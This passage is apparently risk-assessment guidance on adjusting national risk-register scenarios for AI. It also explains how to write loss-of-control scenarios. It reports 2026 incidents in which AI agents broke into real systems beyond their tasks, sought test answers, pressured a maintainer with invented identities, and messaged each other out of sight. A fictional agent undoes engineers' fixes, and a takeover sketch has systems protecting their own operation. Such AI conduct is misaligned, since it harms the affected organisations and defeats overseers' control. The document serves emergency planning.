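Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight centre, helps officials think about possible futures. For its report *Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024), staff drew up a list of 35 plausible disruptions from published research, interviews and workshops. About 500 people from inside and outside government then rated the likelihood and impact of each from 1 (low) to 5 (high), and chose when it might occur.

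One of the 35 disruptions is titled "Artificial intelligence runs wild". In it, AI advances and spreads faster than society can adapt, and few people have a clear idea of which activities involve AI or what it does in them. The descriptions of two others in the top ten also mention AI, although their main causes are different.

| Disruption | Combined rank | Likelihood rank | Impact rank | Expected in |
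|---|---|---|---|---|
| People cannot tell what is true and what is not | 1 | 1 | 8 | 3 years |
| Cyberattacks disable critical infrastructure | 4 | 9 | 7 | 4 years |
| Artificial intelligence runs wild | 6 | 10 | Outside the top 10 | 6 years |

Policy Horizons Canada charted the average scores but did not list them, so the ranks are the clearest result. The AI disruption ranked sixth overall because respondents thought it fairly likely, though they expected at least ten other disruptions to do more damage, including a world war and the collapse of health care.

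This kind of survey score measures respondents' average opinion. The scale doesn't define likelihood in percentages or impact in deaths or costs, so two people who agree about a risk may score it differently, and a score of 4 cannot be converted into a UK likelihood band. The average also hides disagreement. If half the respondents expected a disruption in two years and half in ten, the average would be six years, which no respondent chose.

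The wording also affects the result. "Artificial intelligence runs wild" describes a condition, with no event to mark its beginning, and some respondents may have felt that it already existed in 2024. Its listed effects include biased decisions, manipulated opinion, attacks on infrastructure and pressure on energy and water supplies, but not AI systems escaping human control. Its modest impact rank therefore does not show how Canadians would rate a loss-of-control scenario.

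The survey is still a quick way to find out which risks officials already worry about and which they neglect, before anyone spends months on a full assessment. Policy Horizons Canada also named eight disruptions that deserved more attention than their scores indicated, including a world war and the failure of antibiotics. It noted that people sometimes judge a severe event unlikely because it is hard to imagine. An assessor who polls colleagues about AI could likewise overrule the poll, provided they write down their reasons.

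For each of seven disruptions, respondents also chose two others that it would make more likely. Six disruptions turned out to be closely linked, including AI, cyberattacks, the spread of falsehoods and the breakdown of democracy. This is a quick way to find which risks in a register AI might amplify, but a less reliable reason to raise their scores. The analysts concluded that the links made all six even more probable, but a person who rates the likelihood of a cyberattack may already have AI in mind, so adding the link afterwards would count AI's effect twice.

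In a later report on AI alone, Policy Horizons Canada (2025) set out ten insights and invited readers to consider which assumptions about the technology they should challenge before basing decisions on them. An expert group reviewing a draft AI scenario could usefully ask the same question.

### The approaches compared

| Source | Place of AI | Time horizon | Likelihood | Impact | What an assessor can borrow |
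|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: Willis and colleagues | Mainly an amplifier, with a separate discussion of AI takeover | 30 years | No score; "deeply uncertain" | Four kinds of harm, described without a single score | A chain of events, with the evidence judged at each link |
| United States: White House strategy | Absent as a hazard | None stated | None | None | The demand for realism, if a stated cutoff goes with it |
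| Canada: Policy Horizons Canada | Its own disruption, linked to others | Up to 10 years or more; AI expected in 6 | Average opinion from 1 to 5; ranked 10th of 35 | Average opinion from 1 to 5; outside the top 10 | A quick poll that analysts can overrule, and a map of linked risks |

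## Adjusting existing scenarios for AI

To treat AI as an amplifier, a risk owner has to turn a general belief that AI makes a risk worse into a change in that risk's scenario or scores. A workable method has five steps:

1. Fix the baseline. Write down the current scenario, its likelihood as a percentage, and how much use of AI that percentage already assumes.
2. State the mechanism by which AI changes the risk.
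3. Look for evidence of the mechanism, and of anything working against it, such as better defences.
4. Change the likelihood, the impact or the scenario itself.
5. Record the new percentage and the reasons for it, even if the published score stays the same.

An assessor can look for evidence that "AI lets the same criminals attack twice as many companies", but "AI increases the risk of cyber attack" is too vague to score. *Converging Risks* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a think tank, treats risk as threat multiplied by vulnerability and consequence, and warns that AI may affect all three at once. Scenario writers can break these components down into five mechanisms.

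| Mechanism | What it changes | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| More attackers | Likelihood | People who lacked the skill for the attack can now carry it out |
| More attempts | Likelihood | Incident counts rise while the way of counting stays the same |
| Higher success | Likelihood | AI gets past realistic defences in tests |
| Larger effect | Impact or scenario | One attack reaches more people or organisations |
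| Slower recovery | Impact or scenario | Responders need longer to find and repair the damage |

The likelihood in the register is the chance of an event at a stated level of severity. If AI makes attacks more damaging, some attacks that would have fallen short of that level will now reach it. The scenario's owner can either keep the scenario and raise its likelihood, or write a more severe scenario and estimate its likelihood from scratch. Raising the old likelihood and attaching it to the more severe scenario would count the same effect twice.

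### The arithmetic

Suppose a cyber scenario has a 4% chance of happening in the next two years. The scenario's owner concludes that AI will double the number of attempts and make each one 50% more likely to succeed. Successful attacks would then happen at three times the old rate (2 × 1.5 = 3).

Multiplying 4% by three gives 12%, which is nearly right. But the shortcut fails for likelier events: a 30% risk at four times the rate would come out at 120%. The correct method starts from the chance that nothing happens, which is 1 − p if p is the chance of at least one event. If the rate rises by a factor of k, the chance that nothing happens becomes (1 − p)^k, so the new chance of at least one event is:

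**1 − (1 − p)^k**

For the cyber scenario this is 1 − 0.96³, or about 11.5%.

| Old chance | Rate multiplied by | New chance | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 0.3% | 1 | 2 |
| 4% | 3 | 11.5% | 3 | 4 |
| 6% | 4 | 22% | 4 | 4 |
| 30% | 4 | 76% | 5 | 5 |

The second and third rows show that the published score can miss large changes in likelihood. A scenario at 4% moves up a band if its rate rises by only about a quarter, whereas one at 6% can become almost four times as likely and stay in the same band. The register would show a change in the first case but not the second, even though the second risk grew more. That increase would also justify spending considerably more on prevention, so the owner should record the percentage as well as the band.

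The formula works even if the rate varies over the period, as it does for risks that cluster around an event such as an election. But it assumes that AI raises the rate by the same factor throughout and that one success does not make another more likely. It would therefore give misleading results if one group used a single flaw to break into ten companies in a night.

The choice of k matters more than the formula. The owner in the example assumed that the extra attempts were as likely to succeed as the old ones. If AI mainly brings in newcomers who succeed half as often, the rate rises by a factor of 2.25 and the new chance is about 9%. Running the calculation with a low and a high k is better than defending one number. With k anywhere from 1.5 to 5, the 4% scenario ends up between 6% and 18%, and the score is 4 throughout that range.

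### Counting AI twice

The most common mistake is to add the effect of AI to a baseline that already includes it. Suppose the owner estimated a likelihood of 4% when AI had already doubled the rate of attacks, and now reads that AI triples the rate compared with having no AI. The rate should therefore be multiplied by only 1.5, which gives a likelihood of about 6%. Multiplying it by three would give 11.5%, nearly twice as much. Both figures fall in the 5–25% band, so the register would not show the error.

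Adjusting the 2026 edition's likelihoods for AI risks counting its effect twice. The Cabinet Office announced the new cyber entries "amid a rapid increase in the sophistication and proliferation of artificial intelligence", and risk owners now have to consider AI at every update. The likelihoods probably already account for AI, though the public documents do not show how much of each figure comes from it.

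A baseline with no AI in it is hard to reconstruct. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre judged in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025) that attackers were almost certainly already using AI to study their victims, find weaknesses and write basic malware. It is more practical to date the baseline, for example "AI as attackers were using it in mid-2026", and to adjust only for what has changed since. To find the date, the owner can check when officials gathered the intelligence and whether they asked the experts to allow for AI. The owner should also ask whether the experts allowed for AI's expected progress over the next two years, because if they did, a forecast of that progress is not new evidence.

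Scenario owners can also count the same evidence twice across mechanisms. If AI brings in more attackers, the number of attempts rises too, so multiplying by both increases counts the extra attackers twice.

### Cyber attack

The three new cyber entries have the same scores: a likelihood of 5–25% over two years and a moderate impact. Infosecurity Magazine summarised the scenarios:

- Data infrastructure: attackers break into one or more data centres that house many companies' computers, and steal customer information and intellectual property.
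- Water infrastructure: attackers enter the systems that run a water company's equipment and install destructive malware, so that the company can no longer see or control what is happening. Recovery could take several months.
- Police systems: the attack compromises investigations and prosecutions and cuts officers off from intelligence. The worst effects last several days, but disruption could continue for months.

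There is good evidence that AI will increase the number of capable attackers, but this may not matter much for these scenarios. NCSC judged in 2025 that AI tools would highly likely enable more states and criminals to break into systems, and would help novices, though from a low base. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, are also catching up with closed models. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

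However, the attackers behind the most serious incidents are mostly not novices. According to *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, published by the defence think tank RUSI, NCSC's chief executive Richard Horne linked about three quarters of incidents affecting critical infrastructure to states. The entry on data centres describes a "disruptive and sophisticated" attack. Many more amateurs would add little to the chance of such an attack unless AI also made them sophisticated enough to carry it out.

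**More attempts.** Incident counts do not yet show a clear rise. *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (The Record, 2026) reported Horne saying in April 2026 that NCSC was handling four nationally significant incidents a week, a rate that had been fairly steady since the previous October. He later gave a figure of more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers. RUSI gave the period as the year to May 2026, but Computer Weekly gave it as January to May, which would make the weekly rate more than twice as high. An assessor who used one period for this year's figure and the other for next year's could find a rise or fall that never happened.

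The steady rate is a reason for caution, but it is weak evidence that AI has no effect. NCSC counts incidents serious enough to need its help, so improved defences could hide an increase in attempts. The April figure also came before most of the year's advances in AI.

The strongest evidence that AI could make attacks more likely to succeed comes from AISI's tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes two ranges modelled on small, undefended company networks, where the attacker already had a foothold. A version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10.

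AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), those two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every attempt.

This result makes part of NCSC's 2025 assessment out of date, namely its judgement that fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027. It does not measure the chance that a real attack would succeed, because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and the simulated network had no staff watching for trouble, as a water company would. But safeguards offer less reassurance over a two-year period. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, anyone will be able to get models with similar skills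 and removable safeguards well before the period ends.

AISI also measures the length of the tasks, in human working time, that models complete with 80% reliability. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its November 2025 estimate of every 8 months. Two later models exceeded both trends. An assessor should not use this growth as k. Five doublings in two years would multiply task length by more than 30, but attacks would not become 30 times as frequent, because attackers also need a motive, a target and a way to benefit. AISI cautions that its results do not show how these skills would carry over to defended, real-world systems.

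**Larger effect and slower recovery.** NCSC expected skilled attackers to use automation to operate at greater scale and avoid detection, making them harder to track and stop. This matters most for the water scenario, in which one company loses control of its systems. If AI lets the same group attack several companies in the same week, those companies would all need the same few specialists, which would slow recovery. This would change the scenario, and perhaps its impact score, more than its likelihood. The owner could add a variation with three companies affected and check whether the moderate rating still holds.

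**Better defences.** AI can also help defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers find them. *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026) summarised a US National Academies view that AI raises the danger in the near term but could strengthen security in the long run, given investment and coordination. The benefit will be uneven. NCSC foresaw a divide between organisations that keep up and a large number that do not. Many infrastructure operators risk falling into the second group because their old equipment is difficult to update, so an economy-wide average would understate the factor for a water company.

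NCSC's warnings have become more urgent. In November, NCSC warned in *Cyber chief* (2026) of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, the same period that the register uses for malicious risks. In December, it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Neither warning is an estimate of how likely the register's scenarios are. An AI-powered attack on a water company is much more probable than one that takes months to recover from, and the register scores only the second.

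To see how this evidence might affect the water entry, suppose its owner estimated the chance at 11% in July 2026, accounting for the AI of that time. The score would rise from 4 to 5 if the chance passed 25%, which would require the rate of successful attacks to rise by a factor of about 2.5. If AI's progress since July has raised the rate by half, the chance is 16% and the score stays at 4. If it has tripled the rate, the chance is about 29% and the score becomes 5.

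The tests of success support a large increase, but the incident counts do not yet show one. A reasonable owner could keep the score at 4, extend the uncertainty line on the chart into the top band, and review the entry when NCSC next publishes its incident figures. Moving to 5 would require evidence that attackers are already using these abilities against real operators.

### Biological attack

The UK government's 2026 register has three entries for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Biological attacks are so rare that an assessor has no useful incident count. The main question is whether AI makes such an attack possible for people who already want to carry one out but lack the training. Researchers have tested this by comparing novices given AI with novices who have only the internet. Two such studies from 2026 had very different results.

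In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems relevant to security. They worked at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also did better than experts using only the internet on three of the four sets for which the researchers had experts' results.

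In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI on laboratory tasks that stand in for the stages of producing a virus. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others (four or five people in each group). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences were too small to rule out chance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced success, to 2.62.

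The two results are compatible because AI was good at explaining what to do but much less useful to someone who had never handled the equipment. A risk owner who applied the computer study's factor of four to the chance of an attack would be assuming that knowledge is the only obstacle.

Applying the factor of 1.4 to each stage would be equally wrong. If AI raised the chance of success at each of five independent stages by that factor, the chance of completing all five would rise more than fivefold, yet completion in the trial did not rise. Evidence about the whole process, when it exists, is therefore better than evidence about its parts. However, so few people completed the process that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the completion rate.

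Both studies may understate the risk. The laboratory trial used AI models from mid-2025, which are far behind those of December 2026. AI might also help a trained biologist with the one stage they cannot do alone, but neither study tested this.

When the baseline likelihood is very low, even a small multiplier can change the score. A scenario at 0.1% over two years would leave the bottom band if AI doubled the rate, and the evidence can neither establish nor rule out a doubling. The scenario's owner would do better to give a range with a low confidence rating than to claim that AI has no effect because one trial found none. The owner should also check whether the scenario still assumes the right attacker. If a small group might now be able to carry out the larger attack, which once required a state, the police and intelligence agencies would have to look for different warning signs, whatever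 the likelihood score.

### Interference in democracy

According to Infosecurity Magazine, the new entry on interference in democracy covers attacks on election infrastructure, a deterioration of online information, harassment of candidates or voters, the theft and publication of sensitive information, and foreign involvement in any of these. AI affects each by a different mechanism, so a single factor for the whole entry would mean little.

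Persuasion is the part researchers have measured best. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, reported that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Taken alone, these results suggest that a hostile state could achieve much more with AI.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a case closer to covert interference. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

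For the owner of this entry, the comparison shows that an attacker needs both persuasive skill and a way to get people to sit through an argument. If an open campaign reached a tenth of voters and shifted them all by 21 points, the national average would move by about 2 points. A covert campaign reaching the same people would move it by about 0.1 points. Even these figures probably overstate what an attacker could achieve, because votes are likely harder to change than opinions on one policy, and campaigners on the other side can use AI too.

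The evidence therefore supports only a small increase for covert persuasion by chatbot. It has little bearing on fabricated recordings, floods of false posts or threats sent to thousands of candidates and officials, where AI lowers the cost of each attempt and the attacker doesn't need to persuade anyone in conversation. Stealing and publishing private documents requires breaking into a computer first, so the owner of this entry can use the cyber evidence for that. The owner should then use the same value of k as the owners of the cyber entries, or explain why not.

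Distrust may cause more harm than persuasion. If the public learned that a foreign state had interfered in an election, people might distrust the result even if the interference had not changed it. An assessor would record this distrust under the behavioural and security dimensions of impact, and would not need to show that the interference had changed any votes.

### What the method misses

Multiplying the rate of attacks cannot account for harm that an AI agent causes without a human attacker. AISI acknowledged in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that agents it was testing had taken sustained action against real people, beyond the task it had set them. According to FAS, weak oversight of a powerful system is a vulnerability, but the system itself becomes a threat if people lose control of it.

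The method also adjusts one risk at a time, whereas a single AI failure could set off several. For example, a hospital system, a water company and a bank might all rely on the same AI service, and each might have a 5% chance of a serious failure over five years. If the failures were independent, the chance of all three in that period would be about 1 in 8,000. But if the shared service has a 1% chance of failing in a way that brings down all three, the chance is at least 1 in 100, about 80 times higher. Even if each risk owner had estimated their own 5% correctly, including the effect of AI, the register would still list three separate, moderately unlikely events.

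The consequences would also be worse than the three entries suggest, because each plan may count on the same engineers, generators or emergency staff. The UK government's guide advises infrastructure operators to consider how their plans would work if several emergencies, such as power and water outages, happened at once. Risk owners could do the same for AI by listing the AI services that essential organisations in each scenario depend on and comparing the lists. If a service appears on several lists, the Cabinet Office would need a scenario for its failure.

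## Writing a loss-of-control scenario

Writers need a new scenario for harm that an AI agent causes without a human attacker. "Loss of control" describes only a condition, so they have to turn it into an event that begins on a particular day and stops particular services.

The definition in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025), a RAND Europe study, would help an official decide whether an incident belongs in the entry, but a hospital could not use it to work out how many days it might have to run on paper records. To make the scenario specific enough for that, the writer has to fill in nine fields.

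### The nine fields

- **State of the technology.** The writer gives a date, what AI systems can do by then and how much people let them do unsupervised. The date matters because abilities change so fast. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) notes in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) that the software tasks leading models could finish about half the time grew from 4 minutes long in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Without a date, one reviewer may picture a chatbot and another a machine cleverer than any person, and they will disagree about the scores without knowing why.
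- **Initiating event.** This is the first thing that goes wrong, and whether a person intended it. Intent decides whether assessors look two years ahead or five. "An AI system escapes human control" is too vague, because assessors cannot look for evidence of how often an unspecified event happens.
- **Systems affected.** The writer names the kinds of organisation that lose a service and says how many. "Critical infrastructure" could mean one water company or the whole country, and the impact score depends on which.
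- **Spread.** The scenario needs a route from one organisation to the next, a speed and a stopping point. If the writer leaves out the stopping point, readers supply their own. The stopping point also determines whether a hospital can send patients to its neighbour.
- **Time to detection.** Two times belong here: how long until someone notices a problem, and how long until someone with the power to act understands that an AI system is causing it. A writer who gives only the first will usually make the response start too early.
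- **Response available.** This covers who can stop the system, on whose authority and with how many specialists. If it is blank, planners tend to assume that the capability they are supposed to be testing already exists.
- **Duration.** The clock runs from the first disruption until essential services return. "Prolonged" might mean a weekend or a winter, and nobody can order fuel or arrange shifts for "prolonged".
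- **Recovery.** Backlogs, lost data and repairs continue after services return. For an AI incident, engineers also have to establish that no part of the system is still acting on its own. A scenario that ends when the screens come back on will understate the cost.
- **Assumptions.** An agent scenario cannot leave out the response as completely as the pandemic entry does, because the length of the outage depends on what engineers do. The writer therefore has to list which parts of the response the figures include.

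It is better to make two or three fields severe and keep the rest ordinary than to choose the worst value for every field. A scenario with the fastest spread, the slowest detection and the fewest engineers depends on several pieces of bad luck at once, and may be far less likely than any one of them.

### Incidents in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all reported in 2026 that AI agents had gone beyond their instructions and acted on real computer systems. The writer can use these incidents as a lower anchor, filling in the scenario's fields with values from real events.

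Most of the incidents began in tests of hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents stuck on very hard test questions broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers tests in which its Claude models attacked three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case. In the most serious case in AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press a maintainer to approve it.

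In the Australian incident, OpenAI gave an internal agent the ordinary task of researching medical spending, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

| Incident | First known unauthorised action | Discovery | Known effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 12 May inside OpenAI; 11 July at Hugging Face | 19 July, after a security alert at OpenAI | An internal OpenAI service down from 4 July and rebuilt by 8 July; agents took credentials and limited private data |
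| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August, when OpenAI reviewed old records | Agent read non-public files; OpenAI found no sign of access to patient records |
| Anthropic, four incidents | January for the earliest | 24 July for three, August for the fourth | At worst, access to several hundred rows of a company's data |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July, after a security alert | AISI found no real-world harm |

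Anthropic later published milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Some involved websites run by American government agencies, and the company described the real-world impact as minimal.

#### How long detection took

The time from the first action to discovery ranged from three days at AISI to about seven months for Anthropic's earliest case. Anthropic found all four of its incidents by searching old test records. By the end of July it had reached two affected organisations, neither of which had noticed anything. Hugging Face, by contrast, disclosed the intrusion three days before OpenAI's alert.

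In Australia, most of the delay came after the agent had finished. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September. Agency staff first saw the message nearly 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach three months after it happened and nine days after the email. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach.

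Someone may also see the problem and not understand it. OpenAI found that one of its teams had noticed in late May that agents were using the internet and leaving each other messages without permission. The managers who dealt with the outage in July did not know how significant this was, so they repaired the service and restarted the tests.

#### Why so little harm followed

The agents were trying to finish tasks and had no reason to cause damage for its own sake. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, called the effects of the Medicare breach "relatively minor" because the agent had reached only aggregated statistics. In the AISI case, a human reviewer recognised the malicious code and rejected it. AISI acknowledged that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

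Once people understood what was happening, they stopped the agents quickly. AISI ended every test within about an hour of its alert. But OpenAI's first repair failed. On the day the company finished rebuilding the damaged service, agents regained internet access, and within three days they were inside Hugging Face. A scenario that assumes the first repair works would therefore be more optimistic than what happened at OpenAI.

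Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that all the incidents known by early September had arisen in testing or development, in some cases with safeguards deliberately reduced. He said that existing good practice would almost certainly have prevented them. The incidents are therefore a poor guide to how often commercial products will misbehave. But he pointed out that the affected organisations had all met their own countries' cyber security standards. And an agent that runs a company's computers would already have much of the access that the test agents had to take.

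### Detection and escalation

A year before these incidents became public, Somani and colleagues had found that governments and companies had no common framework for analysing loss of control. Specialists did not agree on which abilities could lead to it or which warning signs were best. Detection relied on developers testing and monitoring their own models, with few independent checks. Somani and colleagues also warned that a model may behave differently in a test than in real use, and that people can modify and run open models without anyone monitoring them.

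The 2026 incidents mostly support this account. Developers discovered most of them, and the public depended on the developers to disclose them. Two cases are evidence against the account, because Hugging Face noticed the intrusion into its own systems and AISI, a government body, detected its own incident within days.

Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and companies' safety frameworks took different approaches. They recommended that developers write and practise rules for escalating incidents to people with more authority and resources, and that governments consider compulsory reporting.

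Officials face the same problem when the attacker is human. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes three sessions in which 15 to 20 senior officials played Cabinet members during a wave of AI-enabled crime. One of the issues they discussed most was when the attacks stopped being a routine operational problem and became a national crisis.

A scenario writer can put a provisional threshold in the response field, such as requiring the operator to call the government once two hospitals have been without their records for four hours. The numbers are arbitrary, but reviewers can debate and improve them. Without a threshold, everyone in an exercise will assume that someone else has called the government.

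### Five possible backgrounds

The incidents show what agents did in 2026. A non-malicious scenario covers the next five years, so the writer also needs an account of how AI might develop in that time. GO-Science published five such accounts in June 2026 with AISI and the science department. They are based on six uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who can access it, whether it stays secure and controllable, how widely people use it, how many jobs it displaces and how far countries cooperate.

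| Future | What AI can do by 2030 | Control and use |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Beats people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Limited use; security measures contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | As in Slow Burn | Wider use; security measures struggle to contain many harms |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | People stay involved in most tasks; systems are mostly secure |
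| Transformation Economy | As in Augmented Growth | People no longer take part in most tasks |
| Take-Off | Beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Systems whose goals conflict with people's pose severe risks; companies neglect safety as they race |

None of these futures is a reasonable worst case. GO-Science excluded likelihood from the project, so an assessor has no probability to compare with a cutoff. The futures also overlap, and one can turn into another, so it would make no sense to assign them probabilities that add up to 100%. Each describes a whole economy, with benefits as well as harms, and doesn't specify when an incident starts or which services fail.

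The way GO-Science selected the futures also shows that it wanted a good spread of possibilities, not the worst plausible one. For the first set, which the new one follows, staff combined the extremes of five uncertainties into 32 possible futures and kept the 13 that made sense. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

The five futures are still useful as background. GO-Science invites policy teams to write narratives for their own sectors by asking what each future would mean for those sectors. A scenario writer can take the state of the technology and some of the assumptions from one of the futures, but then has to decide which existing rules and defences still apply, because GO-Science left out any intervention by the UK government.

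Most worst-case scenarios do not need to be set in Take-Off. GO-Science concluded that AI systems operating outside human control could cause significant harm even without dramatic improvements in their abilities. A ten-day outage set in Take-Off would also depend on Take-Off happening, which is itself uncertain, and reviewers who doubted that might reject the outage too.

### Three versions

A writer who drafts several versions of a scenario, at different levels of severity, can see where they stop being plausible. *The Loss of Control Playbook* also treats loss of control as a matter of degree.

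| | Contained incident | Multi-day disruption | Irreversible loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | AI as it was in 2026 | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
| What happens | An agent enters a few organisations' systems and reads data | An agent that runs live systems disrupts essential services | AI systems hold resources that people depend on and cannot take back |
| How it ends | The operator stops the agent within hours of finding it | Engineers shut the systems down and rebuild them by hand | People never regain control, or do so only at extreme cost |
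| Nearest evidence | The 2026 incidents | OpenAI's internal outage, and the register's scenario for an attack on data centres | No precedent |
| Who would use it | Security teams and regulators | Hospitals, payment companies and emergency services | Ministers, regulators and AI developers |

**The contained incident** could follow the Medicare case almost exactly. An agent doing research enters a public body's website and reads unpublished files, nobody notices for eight weeks, and no services are interrupted. Because this has already happened, it is almost certainly too mild to be the worst plausible version, but it is still a good test of whether a public body would read the warning email.

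**The multi-day disruption** is the version that most emergency planners could use, and a full example follows below.

The irreversible version might begin when companies in many countries give closely related AI systems control of their computers, finances and supply chains. The systems start to protect their own operation, at first in ways that look like ordinary faults. By the time governments agree on the cause, the systems run in so many countries that no authority can switch them all off, and shutting down the networks they use would also stop food deliveries and power. The first five fields are fairly easy to fill, but no response is known to work, and there are no values to enter for duration and recovery.

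All three versions could meet the broad definition of loss of control in the European Union's Code of Practice, but the second probably would not meet the stricter definition in the 2026 safety report. An assessor who adopts the stricter definition could still use the second version under a plainer title, such as "serious AI agent incident".

### A worked example: ten days of disruption

**This scenario is illustrative. The operator, the events and all the figures are fictional.**

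**State of the technology.** It is 2029, and AI agents do most of the routine work in data centres, often for weeks without supervision. A UK operator with six sites runs computer systems for 900 organisations. An agent supplied by an AI developer manages power, cooling, storage and backups, and gives tasks to smaller agents at each site. Since introducing it, the operator has cut its engineering staff from 120 to 40.

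**Initiating event.** At 2 a.m. on a Monday during a July heatwave, the agent can no longer both keep power use below a fixed limit and keep every customer's service running, as its standing instructions require. It starts moving customers' systems between sites and changing settings that it has no permission to change. There is no attacker, and nobody told it to do this.

**Systems affected.** Four of the six sites fail, and 600 customers lose some or all of their services. They include a company that processes a tenth of UK card payments and 25 hospital trusts, which lose access to patient records, test results and scans.

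The problem spreads to four sites within nine hours because the main agent passes its new instructions to the smaller agents, but it stays inside the operator's network.

**Time to detection.** Engineers notice faults within 20 minutes and blame the heat. They correct the settings, but the agent treats each correction as a fault and reverses it. After 30 hours, the operator realises that the agent is the cause.

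**Response available.** The developer can suspend the main agent within an hour of a request, but not the smaller agents, which run on the operator's own computers. The 40 engineers cannot run the sites by hand. Sixty outside specialists start arriving on day 3. The operator has to alert the government once two hospitals have been without their records for four hours. Officials can advise and coordinate but cannot carry out the repairs.

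**Duration.** The disruption lasts ten days.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Four sites fail. Hospitals switch to paper, and some card payments stop working |
| 2 | The operator identifies the agent as the cause, and the developer suspends it |
| 3 | Engineers begin restoring services from backups |
| 4 | The smaller agents, still following their last instructions, disrupt two sites again. The operator shuts down all four |
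| 5–7 | Engineers rebuild the management systems by hand. The payment company moves half its transactions to another supplier |
| 8–10 | Services return one site at a time. Payments return to normal, and the last hospital trust regains its records, on day 10 |

**Recovery.** Hospitals need three months to catch up on postponed appointments and operations and to copy paper notes into their systems. Some customers permanently lose a day of data. The operator works without agents for six months while engineers check that none of the old ones is still running.

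**Assumptions.** The telephone network and the national grid keep working, and there is no other emergency. Hospitals have paper procedures, but few staff have used them for more than a day. Other companies that use the same agent do not have the same failure. The ten days take into account work by the operator, the developer and outside specialists, but not by any new government response team.

#### How well the evidence supports it

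There is some evidence for the initiating event. OpenAI found that its models had never correctly answered 198 of the test's 898 questions before the incident, and that these made up 93% of the questions the agents discussed with one another. AISI also thought that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, although some of its agents broke the rules even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. Conflicting instructions during a heatwave are an ordinary way for a task to become impossible.

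The mistaken diagnosis and the failed first repair are based on OpenAI's July outage. The total duration is consistent with the register's scenario for a cyber attack on data infrastructure, in which systems take days to weeks to recover.

The evidence is weakest for the scale of the disruption. None of the 2026 incidents interrupted a hospital or a payment system, and the one outage OpenAI described was inside its own company. A commercial operator would probably also have more safeguards than the tests did. Reviewers should therefore challenge the number of hospital trusts first. They could check it by asking the largest data-centre operators how many trusts depend on each of them.

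The severe fields are the number of hospitals and the time taken to identify the cause. The spread and most of the assumptions are moderate. Letting the agent reach a second operator, or adding a power cut, would make the scenario much harsher, and the writer would need to estimate its likelihood again from the start.

Planners can work directly from the example. A hospital can calculate how many extra staff it needs to carry test results around the building for ten days, and a supermarket can work out how much cash it would need in its tills. The government can compare the outcome with and without the agentic AI incident response capability that Narayan described, which shares £115 million with a programme on AI biosecurity. If the new team could identify the agent as the cause in 6 hours instead of 30, that might save only one or two of the ten days, since most of the time goes on rebuilding.

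### Planning for the irreversible version

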